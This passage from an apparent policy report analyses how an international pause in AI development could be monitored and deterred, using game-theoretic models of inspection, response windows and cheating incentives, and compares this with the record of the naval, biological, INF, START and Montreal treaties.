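Avenhaus also considers a case where a thorough inspection at the end of the year always finds a breach, but a state gains more the longer its breach lasts. With no earlier inspection, the state complies only if the penalty is larger than the gain from a full year of cheating. One perfect inspection in the middle of the year halves the penalty needed, because no breach can then last more than six months. If the extra inspection misses half of all breaches, the penalty must be at least two thirds of the year's gain, and the best time to inspect is after four months.

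### What deterrence costs

Gan applies these ideas to a pause in AI development. This is a single economist's working paper, and its numbers are illustrative. Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and 4 to strategic control, and says that no evidence guides these choices.

Each state expects half the control if neither gets ahead and all of it if its own breakout succeeds. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both states pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The next table shows the resulting payoffs.

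| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The state advances and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The state waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without an agreement, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma and both race. If both kept to a pause, each would gain 1.5 compared with racing, 0.9 from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs.

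The leader proposes a level of monitoring, which the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and then each secretly decides whether to pause or advance. If one of them cheats, a finding that proves the breach arrives at a random time. The level of monitoring, *m*, is the average number of such findings per month. If a finding arrives within the response window, the victim can restart its own programme and return both states to the race. If it arrives later, the cheater keeps its payoff of 3.2.

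With these payoffs, the threat to restart is credible. The victim has already paid for the monitoring by the time it learns of the breach, so it compares a payoff of 1.0 from racing with 0.6 from waiting. Restarting recovers half of the strategic control, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for the 40 percent chance of catastrophe. It also adds 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 in danger to the state's survival. The gain is larger than the total loss of 0.8, so the victim restarts.

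Given the payoffs, deterrence again requires a 32 percent chance of timely detection. If monitoring produces an average of *m* findings per month, the chance of at least one in a window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*), so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Gan gives both states a window of 12 months at the start of the pause, so *m* must be at least 0.032. At that rate, findings come 31 months apart on average, but because they arrive at random, about a third of breaches would be detected within the first 12 months.

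Neither state will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than the pause raises it, so there is also an upper limit. Before monitoring, the pause raises each state's payoff by 1.5. Each unit of monitoring lowers it by 27, so neither state will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. An agreement is possible if the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating is below this limit, and both states then prefer that minimum. At the start, it lowers each state's payoff by 0.86, leaving 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing.

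At this level of monitoring, a secret breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A rational state with these payoffs doesn't try it, because the 32 percent chance of ending up in a race offsets the gain from winning. But the calculation leaves no margin for error. If a successful breakout were worth 4 to the rival, deterrence would need a 50 percent chance of detection. That takes 0.058 findings per month, slightly more than either state would accept.

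A government could insist on enough monitoring that a breakout would probably fail, rather than just enough to deter one. In this example, that much monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth. If both states spent their entire gain from the pause on monitoring, they would have only a 49 percent chance of detecting a breakout in time. Reducing the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent would cost each state 5.2, more than three times its gain from the pause. A state that could not survive being wrong about its rival would therefore refuse an agreement that passes Gan's test.

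### Why the response window shrinks

The follower in the example is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. This is because about 81 percent of the follower's progress initially comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer left to copy as it catches up. It has to close the last part of the gap with its own slower research.

During the pause, neither side's AI improves, so the visible gap stays the same, but both sides keep adding chips. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating after a year therefore has four times the compute it had when the pause began and does its own research twice as fast. It reaches the level where the leader paused in 8.6 months instead of 12.

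| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, when the window is down to 6.9 months, the least monitoring that deters a breakout equals the most that both states would accept before preferring to race. By month 24, monitoring can still deter a breakout, but it costs so much that both states would rather race. This is what Gan means by saying that agreements have a clock.

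A fixed standard for inspectors fails for the same reason. Suppose the treaty requires them to find any breach within ten months. That is soon enough if the follower cheats at the start, but if it starts cheating in month 12, it could overtake the leader before inspectors find out. American officials reviewing the START nuclear treaty in 1989 also asked whether they could respond to a breach in time, but under a freeze on AI, the time available would shrink as the pause went on. The treaty could tighten the standard every few months, or schedule an earlier end to the pause.

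The next table shows how much the date moves when one input changes.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The victim needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |
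| The leader expects 55 percent of the control in a race | 10.8 |

The 31.8 months under cheaper monitoring are enough for a 36-month pause, because after that the follower cannot catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. Each additional month that the victim of cheating takes to restart its programme shortens the agreement by about four months.

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe falls by about a third if the follower does as much safety research as the leader during a 36-month pause. Applying the same cut to the 10 percent chance of catastrophe assumed in the payoffs raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to about 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting by comparison, and both states have more to spend on monitoring. Checking the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement still lasts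 longer than before if the increase is less than 27 percent. Gan assumes that safety research doesn't speed up either side's progress in AI. If it did, the agreement would lose some of that extra time.

The table suggests that negotiators might also try to slow the growth of compute during the pause. Gan takes that growth as given. A limit on new chips would address the cause of the shrinking window, but inspectors would also have to check the limit.

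### Which assumptions matter most

The most questionable assumption behind the 18.9-month figure is that the follower wins as soon as it passes the paused leader, so the figure should not be read as a forecast. In the calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader if the leader waits the full 36 months, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the final stage first, at month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace.

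A breakout by the follower is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it against the leader's military. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat in this calibration, but the leader might still be tempted. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the pause holds only until month 12.4.

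The more evenly matched two rivals are, the less time there is to detect cheating. A follower six months behind but with the same compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither state in the example would pay for. If the two are level when they pause, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a cheat needs a 12-month lead, the pause holds until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, it never holds.

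Deterrence can fail when a race is very dangerous and also when the danger is milder. The payoffs assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, while the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the paper implies about 80 percent. At 80 percent, the strategic control a victim could recover by restarting is worth only 0.4, less than the 0.6 it would spend on development. The victim would rather let the cheat go ahead, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and the pause then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth so little that the states stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

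This is a problem for the general argument for an agreement, which rests on shared danger. A government that thinks a race would probably kill everyone has the most reason to want a pause, but it also has the least reason to resume racing when its rival cheats. It would need to punish cheating some other way, such as with the trade penalties in the previous section.

Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, not the secrets that inspectors may learn. A commentary in War on the Rocks warns that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. Suppose each state loses 0.5 in this way as soon as the agreement starts, whether it then complies or cheats. Each state will now spend at most 1.0 on monitoring, and the pause holds for just under six months. If the loss is more than about 0.64, the states never agree.

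Leaked secrets could also help the follower catch up with the leader. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which ideas spread from the leader lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and faster leaks would shorten it. An inspection system that revealed how the leader trains its models would therefore expose the leader's secrets and leave it less time to respond.

Finally, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even with monitoring. At the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating, a state that pauses while its rival cheats expects a payoff of only about 0.73, compared with 1.0 if it cheats too. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint is indifferent between complying and cheating at that level, so the slightest doubt is enough to start a race. Raising the initial level from 0.032 to 0.045 findings per month would make complying worthwhile for a state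 that is at least 52 percent sure that its rival will comply. But the extra monitoring uses up most of the gain from the pause, leaving each state only about 0.29 better off than in a race.

### The smallest head start

Another way to compare agreements is by how far ahead the first state to cheat would get. In *Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use this test to choose between two designs. Both depend on a proposed security processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip has done or refuse to run forbidden work.

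In their model, maintaining the balance of power is worth 1 to each state. Winning the race is worth *U*, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Let *r* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *h* the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Complying is better than cheating if

*U* × (1 − *r*) × *h* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie consider *U* = 1.5 and *r* = 10 percent reasonable. With those values, a state would need more than a 74 percent chance of winning for it to be worth cheating first. If early detection leaves the two states with even odds and late detection means the cheat wins, the agreement is stable when the chance of early detection is above 52 percent. That threshold is higher than in Gan's example, but still far from certainty.

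The result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. If *U* is 2, the limit on *h* falls to 56 percent, so even a modest head start makes cheating attractive. Raising the risk of catastrophe to a third brings the limit back to 75 percent.

Aarne and Petrie also state that cooperation is stable, however large the head start, if the danger *r* is above 1/*U*, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/*U*. For *U* = 1.5, the danger needs to be above only 33 percent, not 67, so the mistake makes their case look weaker than it is.

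The same inequality applies to a leader deciding whether to sign. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning the race and values victory at 1.5, it should join only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could offer a reluctant leader concessions to make an agreement more attractive.

In the first of the two designs, the chips only verify compliance, by reporting what they have been doing. If one state breaks the rules or stops reporting, the other can abandon the agreement at once. In the second design, the chips enforce a common set of rules that neither state can change alone.

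Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification is probably more stable than one based on enforcement, because it gives the first state to cheat a smaller head start. Enforcement makes cheating harder, but if one state gets around the locks on its chips, its rival's chips stay locked. The rival then has to work out how to unlock them while the cheating state pulls ahead. The pause example supports their conclusion. If the rival needed two months to unlock its chips, the last safe date would be earlier, at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

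Aarne and Petrie prefer monitoring to locks, but states that have only promised to hold back still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapses, the race that follows could be very fast. Locks would also be better if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, because no other state could respond to a report that quickly. Aarne and Petrie don't think such a rapid gain is currently plausible.

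The model gives losing the race the same value as extinction, 0, though the paper acknowledges that a state would probably prefer conquest by other people to destruction by AI. If losing is worth more than 0, a race is less frightening and cheating is somewhat more tempting. The model also assumes that the agreement collapses as soon as anyone detects a breach. In practice, finding one secret data centre would leave the other state wondering how many more there were. A state caught cheating could try to save the agreement by accepting more intrusive inspections for a while, which might be enough if its head start was still small.

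### When knowing more makes a race worse

In inspection games, information is beneficial because it lets a state respond to cheating. But inspections may also reveal how capable a state's rival is, which could make a race more dangerous.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each can improve its chance of finishing first by skimping on safety. More teams and more hostility between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also rises as the teams learn more about each other. Even if teams learn only their own capabilities, the danger is higher than if they know nobody's.

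Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states that race to deploy a dangerous military technology and choose how much safety to give up for speed. When the states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they discover that they are far apart and harder if they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

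Knowing the gap between two states in the AI race can raise or lower what each expects to gain by rushing. Suppose winning is worth 10, and the states are equally likely to be close together or far apart. Rushing raises a state's chance of winning by 30 percentage points if they are close, which is worth 3, but by only 2 points if they are far apart, which is worth 0.2. A state that doesn't know the gap expects to gain the average, 1.6.

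If the added danger from rushing is 1, states that don't know the gap always rush. Once they know it, they rush only when they are close, which halves the number of dangerous races. If the added danger is 2, states that don't know the gap never rush, because the danger exceeds the 1.6 they expect to gain. Learning the gap then makes them rush whenever they are close. Revealing the gap therefore makes states safer only if they would have rushed without knowing it.

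Both models describe races in which nobody has agreed to stop, so neither result shows that monitoring an agreement is harmful. A state in an agreement mainly needs to know whether its rival is complying, and may not need to know exactly how good the rival's best system is. The distinction matters because proof that the rival has stopped reduces the fear of exploitation, while news that the rival is only just behind may create it.

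In Gan's model, the states have to know how long the follower would take to catch up before they can decide how much monitoring to buy. If they learn that the gap is smaller than they thought, they also learn that the agreement needs more monitoring than they had planned, and perhaps more than they are willing to pay for. If they guess instead, they may buy too little to deter cheating.

The topic page *AI race* on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that if developers come to believe it is safer not to know each other's capabilities, they may adopt a culture of secrecy that makes it harder for rivals to trust each other. A government that hid its AI programme for this reason would look to outsiders much like one preparing a breakout.

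## The record of past arms control and environmental treaties

Rival states could save a great deal of money by limiting their weapons together, but they seldom do. Militaries took about 2.2 percent of the world's economic output in 2016. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, see the same puzzle in arming as in war. A state arms to get a better deal in its disputes, but two rivals could agree on that deal directly and avoid the cost of the weapons. Nearly every state arms anyway, even though wars are rare.

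Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a government can prove what weapons it has by letting its rival inspect them. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would catch a breach at once and neither side would need to trust the other. A full explanation must also cover why governments keep inspectors out.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn about more than the weapons they came to count. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also shows the inspecting state how to attack the base. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. An agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its word.

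### How much a state can afford to reveal

In their model, states A and B divide a fixed benefit in every period. B can try to build a new weapon, and A can respond by attacking or by arming too. Under an agreement, B doesn't arm and A gives it a larger share in return. Each attempt to build the weapon costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If an attempt fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. A can offer B enough to make it comply if

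*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*N* − *P*) − *k*.

As before, *δ* is the weight a government gives to the next period. *S* is what the two states save by avoiding arms and conflict, the most A can offer as a reward. *N* is what B would get once it had the weapon, and *P* is what B gets if A punishes it. The left side is the reward B risks losing, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. A always finds out if B's attempt succeeds, because B then uses the weapon to demand more. The right side is what B expects to gain by trying.

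Suppose *δ* is 0.9 and the benefits are worth 10 in total. Conflict would leave A with 6 and B with 3, so an agreement saves 1. B would get 7 if it had the weapon. Trying to get it would reduce B's benefits by 0.1 and succeed one time in five. A then has to detect at least 61 percent of failed attempts. If its spies and satellites can do that, the two states can make a deal without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise B has to let inspectors in.

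If inspectors learned nothing of military use beyond whether B was complying, some level of inspection would always be enough, no matter how fast B could arm or how slowly A could respond. B would arm without an agreement anyway, so if A saw a breach immediately, it would be no worse off than if it had never signed.

This seems to contradict Gan's model, in which a pause in AI development fails once the response window gets too short. States in Gan's model have to pay for monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman treat as almost free. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both sides can arm. But a country that let its AI programme run down during a pause would respond more slowly than one that had never agreed to pause, so it could end up worse off for having signed.

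Suppose that inspections also improve A's prospects in a conflict by 0.2, at B's expense. A then has to detect 66 percent of failed attempts, because B is weaker without the weapon and has more to gain by building one. If the improvement is more than about 0.31, no agreement is possible. A would want to attack while it had the advantage, B would want to expel the inspectors and arm, and no division of the available benefits would satisfy both.

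The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to build or similar to civilian goods, since inspectors have to look in more places, and worse if a state keeps other secrets at the same sites. A ban on making nuclear bomb material is easier to inspect than a ban on turning it into bombs, because reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, whereas a state could build bombs at many military bases. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, since one more weapon matters much less to a state that already has a hundred.

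### Why governments refused inspectors

Iraq shows how damaging the trade-off can be. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed United Nations inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, explain that the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and that his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether inspections would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

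Between the world wars, the great powers discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspection was feasible, since Britain and France thought their supervision of Germany after 1918 had worked. But Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its military stocks had become. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

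During the Cold War, better spying sometimes removed the need for inspectors. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to the satellites each side had developed in between.

Their evidence is strongest on which weapons states agreed to limit. They study failed negotiations as well as treaties, and their theory explains why the same governments limited battleships but not aircraft in the same years. Their evidence is weaker on how often the trade-off prevents agreement. They chose the cases themselves, and their figure of almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries counts everything states spent in these rivalries, whether or not the trade-off caused it.

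Officials who dislike a treaty can also use secrecy as an excuse to oppose it. This is less likely in the British case, because the worries appear in internal papers. But in the 1980s, Soviet political leaders decided that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. The claim that the trade-off caused the Iraq War is the most doubtful, because it assumes that Washington would have left a disarmed Saddam in power, when it was already supporting attempts to overthrow him.

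Historians also disagree about what governments want from arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers also used arms control to protect their joint dominance over other countries. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026) argues that a century of agreements left the United States worse off because it expected its partners to keep their word. This criticism applies to agreements that rely on good faith, so its relevance to a given treaty depends largely on how that treaty dealt with cheating.

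### Battleships: the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and stop building new ones for ten years. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, and Japan could have 315,000.

Each country wanted to avoid an expensive building race. Japan accepted a treaty that froze its fleet at a smaller size partly because its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought Japan would fall further behind in a race against the much richer United States. In return, the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications on several of their Pacific islands.

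The treaty had no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. American officials considered such ships "easy to count and difficult to hide", according to a later history that Coe and Vaynman quote. A country that cheated would have gained little before its rivals started building too. Spies could miss a ship that was slightly over the weight limit, but the British Admiralty thought such small breaches hardly mattered.

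Japan and Italy both violated the Washington Naval Treaty. James McClure, an American senator, mentioned their violations in the Congressional Record's *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1984), while accusing Moscow of similar behaviour. But the treaty ended because Japan openly withdrew, not because of secret cheating. By then Japan's government wanted to expand and no longer preferred mutual restraint. It gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits two years later, so the other powers had warning.

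### Germs: the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned the development and possession of biological weapons. The United States had given up its own in 1969. As a nuclear power it had little use for them, and it didn't want poorer countries to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet Union could sign and then cheat, which would remove a threat from its rivals while letting it keep its own weapons.

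The Biological Weapons Convention gave governments no right to inspect each other. They could consult about suspected violations but otherwise relied on what each chose to report, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme, much of it inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and learned the scale of the programme only after senior scientists began to defect in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

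The Biological Weapons Convention survived Soviet cheating because nuclear weapons still protected the United States, so the Soviet Union's biological weapons were not decisive. A secret programme to build superintelligence might leave states that kept to an AI agreement without any such protection.

Later attempts to add inspections failed. The United States rejected one proposal because it feared that inspectors would expose companies' proprietary information, so commercial secrets can cause the same trade-off as military ones. Soviet cheating also shows that one state's compliance is weak evidence of the other's. The United States kept its side of the agreement for years and got no restraint in return.

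### Missiles: the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States wanted to remove the SS-20 missiles that threatened its European allies, and the Soviet Union wanted to remove the American Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes.

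The missiles' launchers could move at night, so satellites couldn't keep track of them. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed letting inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time. The Soviets refused. The Americans then realised they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that held secrets about radar and stealth aircraft.

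The two sides solved the problem by inspecting much less. Each let the other permanently monitor one production site and visit declared bases. At the Soviet site, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes equipment that distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by the neutrons from its warheads. In a history it began in 1989, the On-Site Inspection Agency, which carried out the American inspections, called both the permanent monitoring and the inspections remarkable changes in dealings between the superpowers.

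The inspectors might still have missed a hidden missile. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* argued that this didn't matter much, because the Soviets could not have tested the missiles, trained troops to use them or maintained their bases without American intelligence noticing. A few untested missiles in a warehouse would have been of little military use. AI models differ because a developer can test a model in the data centre where it was trained.

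Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, more than two thirds of them Soviet. Inspections ended in 2001 as planned. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and claimed that American missile defence launchers in Europe broke the treaty. Five years of accusations and sanctions didn't settle the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

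American intelligence detected the Russian missile that violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but the treaty still failed because no response that Washington was willing to make persuaded Moscow to give the missile up. The United States also had less reason to preserve the treaty because it didn't limit China, which had built a large force of similar missiles.

### Warheads: START and New START

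The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. The Americans were most worried about heavy Soviet missiles, which could each carry many warheads. *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification* (Thomson, 1992) lists halving that force among Washington's aims, and the treaty limited it to 154 missiles. The Soviets wanted to restrain American forces, including missile defences. For years they refused to sign unless Washington promised to stay in the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but they dropped that demand in September 1989, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1989–1992, Volume XXXI, START I, 1989–1991*.

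President George H. W. Bush ordered a review of the American position in March 1989. His officials had to judge verification by asking:

1. What information would a measure provide?
2. How significant would a violation be?
3. Could the United States take countermeasures in time?

The Congressional Research Service (1982) distinguished monitoring, which collects information, from verification, which also involves judging how much a violation matters and what to do about it. It gave an example of a significant violation: if a treaty reduced missiles but left their silos standing, the Soviets could hide extra missiles and later put them in the empty silos. They could then expand their force much faster than if they had to build new silos.

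A violation can also be obvious but unimportant. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk that clearly broke the treaty on missile defences but would have done little to help shoot down American missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* nevertheless counted such tracking radars among its most serious examples of Soviet violations, and complained that officials kept assuming violations were too small to matter. A test based on significance allows such disputes, because a government that wants to keep a treaty has reason to call violations minor and its critics have reason to call them serious.

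The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes the American standard for verification as detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. START met this standard with several overlapping checks, so a hidden missile would have left a gap in the records from at least one of them. Each side used satellites and exchanged detailed data on its forces, and neither was allowed to hide the signals its missiles sent during test flights. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991), the treaty also provided for twelve kinds of inspections and exhibitions and for permanent monitoring of the factories that assembled mobile missiles.

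The United States refused limits on nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships, partly because it considered such limits impossible to verify. The treaty covered what the two sides could check and left out some weapons they had reason to fear.

Cheating on START would have gained either side little, because each was allowed thousands of warheads and a few dozen more wouldn't have made a successful first strike possible. The treaty came into force in December 1994, and both sides had made the required reductions by 2001. Its successor, New START, came into force in 2011 and reduced the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. It also dropped some of the more elaborate checks, including permanent monitoring at missile factories. The Arms Control Association defended this by pointing out that the old checks came from a more dangerous period, and that inspections need to check compliance with a treaty's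 limits rather than gather intelligence for its own sake.

In 2021, the United States and Russia extended New START for five years. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, American critics thought Washington should have used the extension to demand talks on weapons the treaty didn't cover. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty because of Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the warhead limits, but neither could still inspect the other, because of a dispute that had nothing to do with cheating on nuclear weapons.

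New START expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump called for a new treaty instead. Each country was then legally free to add warheads, and would have to use satellites and spies to estimate how many the other had. Fujimoto and Benz see the expiry as a sign of how hard it would be to get major powers to open up their military AI, though they note that some arms control experts still expect binding agreements.

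### Chemicals: the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited and later phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and aerosols. Each country wanted the others to stop because the gases did the same damage whoever released them. A country that stayed out of the treaty could have kept using cheap chemicals and taken over production from the members.

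To prevent this, members banned trade in CFCs with non-members and later extended the ban to some products containing them. Enforcing the ban was in members' own interest, for the reason Barrett gives. Poorer countries also received payments, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

Governments report how much of each CFC they produce and use, but scientists can also measure these gases in the atmosphere. In 2018, researchers found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using CFC-11 to make foam because it was cheaper than the alternatives. Chinese authorities acted against the producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

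In this case companies were cheating, apparently without their government's approval. It took about six years to find them, but that was soon enough because CFCs do their damage slowly and the ozone layer can recover. An AI agreement would also depend on governments controlling private companies, but one illegal training run might do irreversible damage in much less time. A secret training run also doesn't release anything into the air that a foreign scientist could measure.

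### Would states have done it anyway?

States keep most of the treaties they sign. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes concluded that most violations come from unclear rules or states' lack of capacity to comply, so treaties should rely more on assistance and discussion than on punishment.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom challenged this conclusion in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states comply so often because most treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. If a navy plans to build ten ships, it will comply fully with a limit of ten without changing its plans, but a limit of four would tempt it to cheat, and the treaty would need real punishments to survive. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise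 have done, and they expect deeper treaties to need stronger enforcement.

Several of the five agreements seem to have required steps that the United States had already taken or had its own reasons to take. It had abandoned biological weapons before it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would benefit the country far more than it cost, even if no other country acted. In February 1990, two senior senators warned President George H. W. Bush that Congress would not pay for several new nuclear weapons without a breakthrough in arms control. The next month, he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give up mobile missiles with multiple warheads, which included one of the weapons the senators had warned him about.

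The Soviet Union's behaviour also fits their argument. The Biological Weapons Convention required a great deal of a government that wanted such weapons, but it had no means of enforcement and failed to restrain the Soviets. The INF Treaty is harder to reconcile with the argument, since the United States and the Soviet Union both destroyed modern missiles that they had recently deployed at great expense.

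Later researchers tried to measure how much treaties change behaviour. In *International Law and State Behavior*, Beth Simmons (2000) found that governments that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for foreign trade were more likely to keep those payments free. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that most of this apparent effect was explained by differences between signers and other governments that existed before signing. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that signing still made a difference when they compared signers with similar countries that hadn't signed.

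The closest evidence on weapons comes from *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after allowing for the kinds of states that joined. But this kind of comparison can't fully account for a government's private intentions, which affect both whether it signs and whether it later builds a bomb. It also requires many countries, so it can't show what a treaty between two superpowers achieved.

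Despite the selection problem, a shallow treaty can still be useful. In a trust dilemma, a treaty that reassures both states can change what they do without requiring either to act against its preferences. But if an AI agreement only banned systems that neither state planned to build, years of perfect compliance wouldn't show that the agreement could survive once one of them wanted to build such a system.

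### What the lasting agreements had in common

Each agreement that held for a decade or more limited something specific that each side wanted the other to stop. Under the missile treaties and the Washington Treaty, each side could count most of its rival's weapons, and building a decisive number in secret would have taken years. Where satellites and spies weren't enough, the parties found inspections narrow enough to protect their other secrets. A small violation didn't threaten any state's survival, so the wronged side could investigate and negotiate before responding.

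None of these conditions helped once a government no longer wanted the bargain. Japan left the naval treaty openly, the United States left the INF Treaty after years of public dispute, and Russia announced its suspension of New START. These cases support Barrett's view that keeping countries in a treaty is harder than stopping members from cheating. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, similarly argues that we need to know whether rivals want to negotiate an agreement before working out how to enforce it.

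Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that existing arms control is not ready for military AI. They cite three differences between AI and nuclear weapons from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies are developing AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. AI is digital, while nuclear weapons need large physical facilities. AI may also change while diplomats are still negotiating, rather than over decades as nuclear weapons did.

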